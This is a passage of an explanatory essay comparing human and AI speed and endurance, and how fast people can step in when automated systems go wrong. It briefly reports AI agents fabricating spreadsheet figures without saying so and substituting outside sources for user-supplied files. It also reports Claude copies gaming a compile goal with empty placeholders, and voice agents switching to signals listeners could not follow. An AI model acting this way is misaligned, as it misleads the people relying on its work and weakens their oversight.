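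A typist's fingers might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. The table below shows some other rates they collected.

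| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards (record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

These figures cover a tenfold range, so "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million cone cells in an eye can each transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion, and that a person uses about one in every 100 million of those bits.

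### Objections to the estimate

The most direct objection is that the estimate omits most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

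This objection matters a great deal for robots. A table tennis player's brain continually adjusts dozens of muscles, and a robot arm needs a computer to do similar work. The objection matters less for office work, where the output is mostly words and decisions.

The rate also depends on what counts as information. The table gives 39 bits per second for speaking but 13 for listening. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. Someone who hears the first half of a familiar word can guess the rest, so its sounds carry less new information than counting them separately would suggest. Reading rates also depend on how information is counted. Xie and Alanwar cite an average speed of 238 words a minute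 for non-fiction, which comes to about 20 bits per second with the conversion that Zheng and Meister used for typing, not 28 to 45.

Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure captures only the slowest and most compressed part of behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires precise finger control, but the measure doesn't count this because it only carries out the decision. People might also have a faster inner stream of plans that never shows in their behaviour, and Jiang considers the size of any such stream an open question.

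Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant would let Elon Musk communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, no faster than by telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist thanked in their paper's acknowledgments, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, although nobody knows why.

### Reading, speaking and generating text

Speeds are easier to compare in words per minute than in bits. The human speeds below come from the sources above, including The New York Times, which reports the average typing speed from a study of 168,000 volunteers. The model speeds are round numbers, not measurements of particular products, and assume that a token is three-quarters of a word.

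| Activity | Words per minute | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average typing | 51 | 0.2 times |
| Fast typing | 120 | 0.5 times |
| Recommended pace for narration | 160 | 0.7 times |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 1 |
| Model at 50 tokens a second | 2,250 | 9 times |
| Model at 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 19 times |
| Model at 1,000 tokens a second | 45,000 | 189 times |

A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 38 times as fast as a good typist types and 19 times as fast as an average person reads. Its output is about 375 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's conversion for typing, and they expect machines to reach thousands of bits per second.

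A model that writes quickly can still be slow to answer, however, because many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Suppose one writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, followed by an answer of 300 tokens, or about 225 words. The answer starts after 60 seconds and ends after 63. A person who knows the subject might start talking after two seconds, but would need another 84 to say the same words at narration pace. The person can therefore give a yes or no sooner, but the model finishes a full explanation first.

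Extended reasoning can thus use up most of the speed advantage, though it may produce a better answer. Running several chains of reasoning in parallel and choosing the best can also improve the answer, but it doesn't shorten any one chain. An agent also has to wait for its tools. A ten-minute software test takes ten minutes however fast the agent writes.

AI systems have a clear advantage in working on many things at once. Zheng and Meister observe that even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. A company with enough chips can run 1,000 copies of a model, each working on a different problem.

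Xie and Alanwar argue that two machines also have no reason to communicate at the pace of language, which suits human listeners. They describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began a conversation in English, confirmed that they were both AIs, and switched to modem-like sounds that nobody listening could follow. They warn that systems that stop using language internally would be harder to audit.

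### Agents and people on the same tasks

The most useful comparison is between people and agents doing the same work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares them on 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. Three qualified freelancers did each task, 48 people in total, and they could use any software they liked. Four agents also did every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. A program checked the results at several stages.

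On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. At that rate, a job that takes a person an hour would take an agent about seven minutes. The paper's introduction also says that agents took 96.6% fewer actions, but this overstates the difference in speed because an agent can write a whole file in one action, while a person's typing counts as many.

The agents were also much cheaper. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, and OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude.

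However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. Some of their failures were also hard to spot. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. People often did more than the instructions required. Two-thirds of the freelancers who designed a landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, but none of the agents did.

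The 88.3% figure covers only the successes, so it overstates the time an employer would save. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes for a job, and an agent needs seven but the person must spend 15 minutes checking the result. If the agent fails half the time and the person must then redo the job, the average is 7 + 15 + 30 = 52 minutes. The saving falls from 88% to 13%, and it would disappear if checking took 23 minutes.

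Splitting the work between a person and an AI can be more effective. In one data analysis task, Manus couldn't find the right files. When a person found them first, it completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person working alone. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who had it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. The 17.7% figure is weak evidence because it comes from about three people. Only about a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI at all, and three-quarters of those used it for particular steps.

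All of these agents date from 2025, and GPT-4o was already old by then. Current agents would probably succeed more often, but they may take longer if they reason more before acting. The cost and time figures could therefore be higher or lower now.

### What happens to the whole job

Amdahl's law, introduced earlier for computers with many processors, also applies to a job in which only some steps get faster. The formula is the same, except that f is now the share of the job that gets faster, and s, how many times faster that share gets, replaces the number of processors.

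Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI can do 80 hours of it 100 times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 48 minutes, but the other 20 stay the same, so the whole project takes 20.8 hours and is finished about 4.8 times as fast.

| What gets faster | Hours for the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| 80 hours, by 100 times | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 80 hours, by 1,000 times | 20.1 | 5.0 |
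| 80 hours, by 100 times, and the other 20 hours, by 2 times | 10.8 | 9.3 |

Doubling the speed of the slow steps nearly doubles the overall speed, while making the fast steps another ten times faster saves less than an hour.

Software development is a good test because developers leave a record of their work at several stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. They measured coding activity by counting commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code. Commits rose by 40% with tools that suggest the next lines of code. The cumulative increase was 140% once developers also had agents that work with them interactively, and 180% once agents that work on their own were added.

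The gains were much smaller at later stages. According to MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

If we treat the rise in commits as a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding and the rise in releases as a 1.3-fold speed-up overall, Amdahl's law implies that coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only about 56%. This is a rough estimate because commits vary in size, and developers may save their work more often or make smaller changes when they use AI.

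Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by what economists call weak links, meaning that the slowest stage of a process limits its output. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero the two only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean that more of one can increasingly make up for a lack of the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, giving equal weight to AI effort A and human effort H, is

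output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1 and A rises to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. However far A rises, output never rises by more than 26%. If H doubles as well, output more than doubles. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the gains from raising A alone are close to the 30% increase in releases.

App usage figures are weaker evidence about speed. People have limited time for apps, so total usage might stay flat even if developers produced twice as many good ones. A new app can also become popular by taking users from an older one. The gap between commits and releases is more informative, because a developer doesn't need new users to release something.

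### Can AI speed up the slow steps too?

Amdahl's law gives a job's overall speed-up for given values of f and s, but both can change. In the 100-hour project, once AI has sped up the first 80 hours, the remaining 20 take up 96% of the time, so people have a strong reason to automate those next. If AI could also do 15 of those 20 hours of work 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from 4.8 to about 17.

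Better thinking can also reduce the number of slow steps. Suppose researchers need ten month-long rounds of an experiment. An AI system can't shorten each round, but five might be enough if it chose more informative experiments. It might also suggest running several experiments side by side, or replace some with simulations. Similarly, according to *Superintelligence 5*, each of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so a mind that was only fast could work out how to organise many minds better.

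This is a good reason not to treat a present bottleneck as permanent, but some steps are much harder to speed up than others. A trial that follows patients for a year can't finish sooner. Customers need time to decide whether they like a product, and a court or regulator may take months to reach a decision. Removing human review from software development would probably speed up releases, but the review is there to catch mistakes. A later section discusses its drawbacks and value.

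The results from GitHub suggest that AI tools had not done much to speed up the slow steps by the time of the study. As the tools went from suggesting lines of code to working on their own, commits rose by 180% but releases rose by only 30%. More capable agents could change this by testing, documenting and packaging software as well as writing it. Researchers could check this by tracking commits and releases over several more generations of tools. If AI is speeding up the slow steps, releases should start to catch up with commits, even if coding gets no faster.

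## What is gained by working without sleep?

Even a machine that thought and moved at human speed could get more done in a week than a person, because it wouldn't have to stop. It could also keep watching for something rare, which people do badly even when they are wide awake.

### Why people are bad at keeping watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British air force wanted to know in 1943 why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and Norman Mackworth, the psychologist whose work Fitts drew on, took on the question. He devised a test in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported when it occasionally made a double step. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

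Mackworth published his results in 1948. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the research since then, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that people clearly missed more signals after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to concentrate had no effect. Other laboratories found the same pattern. The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it happens in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

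Psychologists still disagree about what declines. An operator may miss a faint blip because they have become worse at telling blips from noise, or because they have become more reluctant to report one they aren't sure about. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real signals that the person reports, F is the share of non-signals that they wrongly report, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve.

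Suppose an operator starts with a hit rate (H) of 84% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 16%, which gives a d′ of about 2. If an hour later H has fallen to 69% and F to 7%, d′ is still about 2, so the operator can tell signals from noise as well as before but has become more cautious. If H has fallen to 69% but F is still 16%, d′ has dropped to about 1.5, and the operator has become worse at telling signals from noise.

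In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. Some researchers tried to reconcile the two findings by suggesting that caution matters more when events are slow and sensitivity when they are fast. Klein and Feltmate suggest that people may instead stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so their correct detections and false alarms both fall, and the results can look like a mixture of greater caution and lower sensitivity.

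The right remedy depends on why an operator is missing signals. Rewards for reporting doubtful signals might help an operator who has become too cautious, but one who has stopped looking probably needs a break or a replacement. A simple detector program has neither problem. Its threshold stays where its designer set it, so it misses the same faint signals at 4 a.m. as at noon and raises the same false alarms. Constant attention of this kind may explain part of Waymo's safety record.

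Lack of sleep makes people perform even worse. Someone who has been awake all night reacts more slowly and has brief lapses in which they don't respond to anything. A short break can relieve boredom, but it doesn't replace the missing sleep.

### Covering all 168 hours

A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock would take 4.2 people working 40 hours each, if there were no holidays or handovers. If each person works 45 weeks a year, they cover 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours, and the post needs 4.9 people. With three shifts a day and half an hour of overlap at each handover, it needs 5.2. If the job is to watch for rare signals, and two people take turns every half-hour to stay alert, it needs more than ten, although the person off watch can do other work.

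Each handover can also lose information. The person leaving has to explain what is happening and what happened recently, both of which Fitts thought a controller must understand to take over in an emergency. A machine can keep a complete record, but it has downtime too. A service that works 99% of the time is down for about 1.7 hours a week.

A machine that works without sleep can finish a fixed amount of work sooner. A 1,000-hour job takes 25 weeks for a person working 40 hours a week, and six weeks for a machine of the same speed running around the clock. Endurance alone can make a machine about four times as productive as a full-time worker. This is half the gain from speed measured by Wang and colleagues, whose agents took 88% less time on the tasks they completed.

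The gain from working without sleep is often reduced because much work depends on other people. An agent that needs a decision from its owner at 11 p.m. and gets it at 9 a.m. has lost ten hours. Endurance is most useful for events that need a response before morning, such as a patient's heart stopping or a burglar entering a warehouse.

### Do machines get worse during long runs?

AI agents don't get tired, but they do make mistakes, and a long job gives them more chances to make one. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is therefore

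n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | About 6,930 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small improvements matter more than they seem to. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete a job ten times as long.

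The formula assumes that reliability stays the same throughout the job and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption. They gave language models a list that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

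Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but the accuracy of the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that fall would have taken 69 turns, so the models were becoming less reliable as they went on.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they corrected every earlier answer, the models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone lowered accuracy. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Very large models did well after 100 correct turns, but earlier mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

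Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that didn't reason first. The decline therefore depends partly on how people set up an agent, and they can reduce it by starting each stage of the work in a new context.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini one in 540. These models date from 2025, and a spreadsheet could do the same sums without mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence of why models fail than of how long current ones can last.

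*LEAD* (2026) describes the same weakness in puzzles that need many simple steps and argues that a model can stay reliable over a long task only if something divides the task into parts. An agent that catches its own errors can also stay reliable for much longer than the formula implies. If each step is 99% reliable and a checker catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten, the effective reliability per step is 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

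### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced the best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

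P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent's time horizon measures how much human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long it can work by itself, as people often assume (METR, 2026). Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in an hour or two. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon on a series of short jobs. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each.

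Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures as of October 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (margin of error 5.3 to 60.6 hours) and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR put the newer Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR couldn't be more precise because only five of its 228 tasks were that long, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

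The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows that compounding errors are only part of why agents fail. If Opus 4.6 had a constant risk of failure for each hour of human work, a 50% chance of success on 12-hour tasks would imply an 80% chance on 3.9-hour tasks, more than three times the measured figure. Agents must also fail at some fairly short tasks for reasons other than length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

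An agent that works all night can retry a task many times, but this helps only if it has some chance of succeeding. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and a reliable test shows when one has worked, five independent attempts give the agent a 97% chance of completing the task.

The same proportional increase on METR's scale isn't always equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

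METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

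AI agents do much worse on real work than METR's horizons suggest. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart.

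Part of this gap comes from how each side measures time. METR's professionals were new to each task, and someone who already knows a project can be up to ten times as fast, so METR's task times are longer than an expert would need. OpenAI also uses a strict standard, counting a task as completed only if nobody stepped in. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks. But even a tenfold correction would not close the gap, and the rest is probably because real work is much messier.

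### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves. Mistakes in this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many of these mistakes.

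The port took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

He used about 50 workflows over the 11 days. Each was a loop in which copies of Claude worked through a list of tasks, such as files to translate or errors to fix. Typically, one copy made a change, two others looked for mistakes in it and a fourth applied their corrections. At the busiest times, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies in each, or 64 in total.

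Sumner estimates that one engineer would have needed three years, about 100 times as long. His records allow a rough estimate of how much of that difference came from working continuously, from running many copies and from the speed of each copy.

According to the hourly counts Sumner published, the copies made at least one commit in 207 of the 234 hours between the first commit and the last. Only about a third of all commits came between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays. If the copies had worked only in those hours, at the same rate, the port would have taken about 23 working days, or nearly five weeks, which is a little over three times as long as it took with continuous work.

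The port used 690 million output tokens, which gives a way to estimate the effect of running many copies. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy would have needed 80 days to write them, even without stopping to compile or test. Running copies side by side therefore accounts for a factor of about seven, and the remaining factor of about four comes from each copy working faster than an engineer.

The last two figures depend heavily on the assumed writing speed. At 200 tokens a second, running many copies would account for a factor of less than four and speed for about eight. If an engineer could do the work in half the time Sumner estimated, the factor for speed would halve. The factor for continuous work is more certain because it comes from the hourly log, although commits vary greatly in size.

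Progress was also uneven, even though the copies worked through the night. They made about 3,800 commits on 6 May and only 55 on 10 May. Sumner attributes some of the uneven timing to a slow disk, which a single search could freeze for minutes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the translation itself took about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and most of the remaining time went on about 16,000 compiler errors and then on failing tests.

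The copies also misunderstood what Sumner wanted. When he told them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He says the problem stopped within a few hours. Earlier, copies sharing files had interfered with one another's work within two minutes of starting, and he had to ban the commands responsible.

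No single copy had to stay reliable for 11 days. The old program was already split into 1,448 Zig files, which Sumner divided among separate copies, and each reviewer saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. *LEAD* recommends this kind of division, and starting each copy fresh may also have prevented the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. Much of the port also wouldn't count as one long task on METR's scale, because people could have divided up the files too.

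The project suited unattended work unusually well because the old program defined what the new one should do, and existing tests made more than a million checks. Sumner still spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the workflows. Anthropic says its developers also used this kind of workflow to move ten code packages to new languages within a month, though this is again the company's own account.

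By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port introduced, and Sumner's team had fixed them all. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages, but Rust leaves it out of the finished program. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code, its programming tool, since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy.

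## Can people step in before harm is done?

An agent that works quickly and never sleeps can also do damage quickly and at any hour. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), saw this problem long before such agents existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people act so slowly that they may lose effective control of their machines. For example, by the time a driver reacts to what they see and stops the car, it may already have hit a wall.

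The argument applies even if the machine is no more intelligent than its owner. Wiener thought that people could probably come to understand anything a machine did, but that this might happen long after it had finished, when even correct criticism would be too late to help.

Wiener also argued that the power to stop a machine isn't enough. He compared its owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The harm depends on how much a machine can do before its owner finds out, and computers work faster than bottling machines.

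### Four parts of the delay

Before people can stop something harmful, they have to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. If harm builds up at a steady rate r, the total is

H = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄)

where the four times are for noticing, understanding, deciding and acting.

Suppose a billing system starts sending out 200 wrong invoices a minute. The staff take 10 minutes to notice, 30 to find the cause, 15 to get a manager's permission to shut the system down and 5 to do it. By then it has sent 12,000 wrong invoices. A button that shut it down instantly would prevent only 1,000 of them. If the staff could shut the system down as soon as they noticed a problem, without finding the cause or asking permission, they would prevent 9,000.

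Some harm happens all at once, as when a missile hits an aircraft, and a response that comes slightly too late prevents none of it. Harm can also accelerate. If a fault costs $1,000 on the first day and the daily cost then doubles each day, stopping it after five days limits the total loss to $31,000, but stopping it after ten days leaves a loss of more than $1 million.

### Drivers who have seconds to respond

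In simulator studies, drivers take about three seconds on average to respond when an automated car signals them to take over, although the time varies a great deal with the situation and with what the driver was doing. In three seconds, a car on a motorway at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres. With the firm braking assumed earlier, it needs another 64 metres to stop.

A person can also respond quickly without regaining control. The blindfolded pilots in Fitts's report took about a second and a half just to begin moving the controls. A driver can grab the wheel in that time without knowing what is in the next lane.

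Some drivers don't respond at all. The Straits Times column on human control describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. The column presents this as an example of people trusting machines too much. If that is right, these drivers failed to decide to step in because they expected the car to deal with the object. A louder alarm would help them notice a hazard sooner, but might not persuade them that they had to act. The supervisor in the Tempe crash, by contrast, noticed too late because she was looking at a phone.

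### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the crew that shot down the Tornado acted on the system's recommendation and thought they were defending their own post.

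A human was therefore in the loop, but the crew had little time to question the system's output. A missile flying at 700 metres per second would cover 20 kilometres in less than 30 seconds. The crew also had reason not to wait, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. But operators can only do that if they know what is in the sky around them. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

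Extra time alone might not have saved the aircraft. The panel also found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that the Patriot crews couldn't combine their radar data with data from other battlefield sensors. A crew that had spent another twenty seconds looking at the same wrong label would probably still have believed it. They needed a second source of information, such as a radio call or another unit's radar, and enough time to use it.

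Machine speed was only part of the reason for the deaths. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was lost because of several problems that compounded one another. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Speed made these failures harder to correct because it left people little time to discover them.

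### A five-second pause in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two American financial regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traces the fall to a single large sale.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This rule could work badly because heavy trading doesn't always mean there are plenty of buyers.

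High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to resell them. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading made the sale program sell faster, although few people wanted to buy. The price fell by 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

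At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard operates when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades were made. The exchange then held an auction to set a new price, as it does at the start of each day. In an auction, the exchange gathers orders before it matches them, so being a millisecond faster helps much less.

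The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the mutual fund program that had started the fall kept selling until about 2:51. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation, so the pause would have come far too late if the exchange had needed to understand the problem before it acted.

In *The Five-Second Pause*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives a similar account of why the pause worked. He cites a market professional who thought five seconds gave traders "ample time" to consider whether to return. This seems plausible for people who were already watching the price and knew what they would pay, but it was hardly enough time to find out why the price had fallen.

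The recovery began so soon after the pause that coincidence seems unlikely. Still, one successful pause is limited evidence, because prices might have recovered without it once they were low enough to attract buyers. The market also didn't return to normal immediately. The gap between buying and selling prices soon narrowed, but far fewer orders were waiting than before, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting*.

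### Other pauses made the crash worse

Trading in individual shares went badly wrong just as the E-mini was recovering. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. At other firms, people watched the trading with what MacKenzie calls a large red stop button on their screens. When prices fell, the systems stopped trading and people pressed the buttons.

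Each firm had a good reason to stop, since it couldn't tell whether the prices were real, a fault in its data or the result of a disaster it hadn't heard about. But these firms normally supplied many of the offers to buy and sell. When they withdrew together, ordinary investors kept sending orders but had nobody to trade with at a sensible price. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, while shares in the auction house Sotheby's rose from about $33 to $99,999.99. Firms had posted those extreme prices as placeholders, only because a rule required them to always quote a price.

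People couldn't replace the machines quickly. According to the regulators' report, some firms went back to trading by hand but had to stick to some of their usual shares because they couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the normal volume.

The two kinds of pause had opposite effects largely because of who stopped trading. All E-mini trading happens on one exchange, so the five-second pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment. In the share market, the firms stopped separately, and trading continued without them.

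Monitoring each program for unusual behaviour might not have given much warning either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders in the E-mini followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. This time, however, the market had few other buyers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software installation error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new code to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, where an old function started running again. The function should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but an earlier change had disabled the counter that tracked them.

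Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes to fill 212 customer orders, nearly 19,000 trades for each order. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Knight had a chance to notice the fault before it lost any money. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. The firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.

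Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw that the firm was building up a huge position, but they couldn't tell why. The trades went into an account that also held shares from other sources. The monitoring software didn't display the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still sending orders. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which gave those servers the same fault as the eighth.

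Understanding the fault was therefore the slowest part of the response, and staff could have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting the system first and looking for the fault afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do this. Without one, an engineer would have had to decide alone whether to cut off the firm's customers because of a problem that nobody yet understood.

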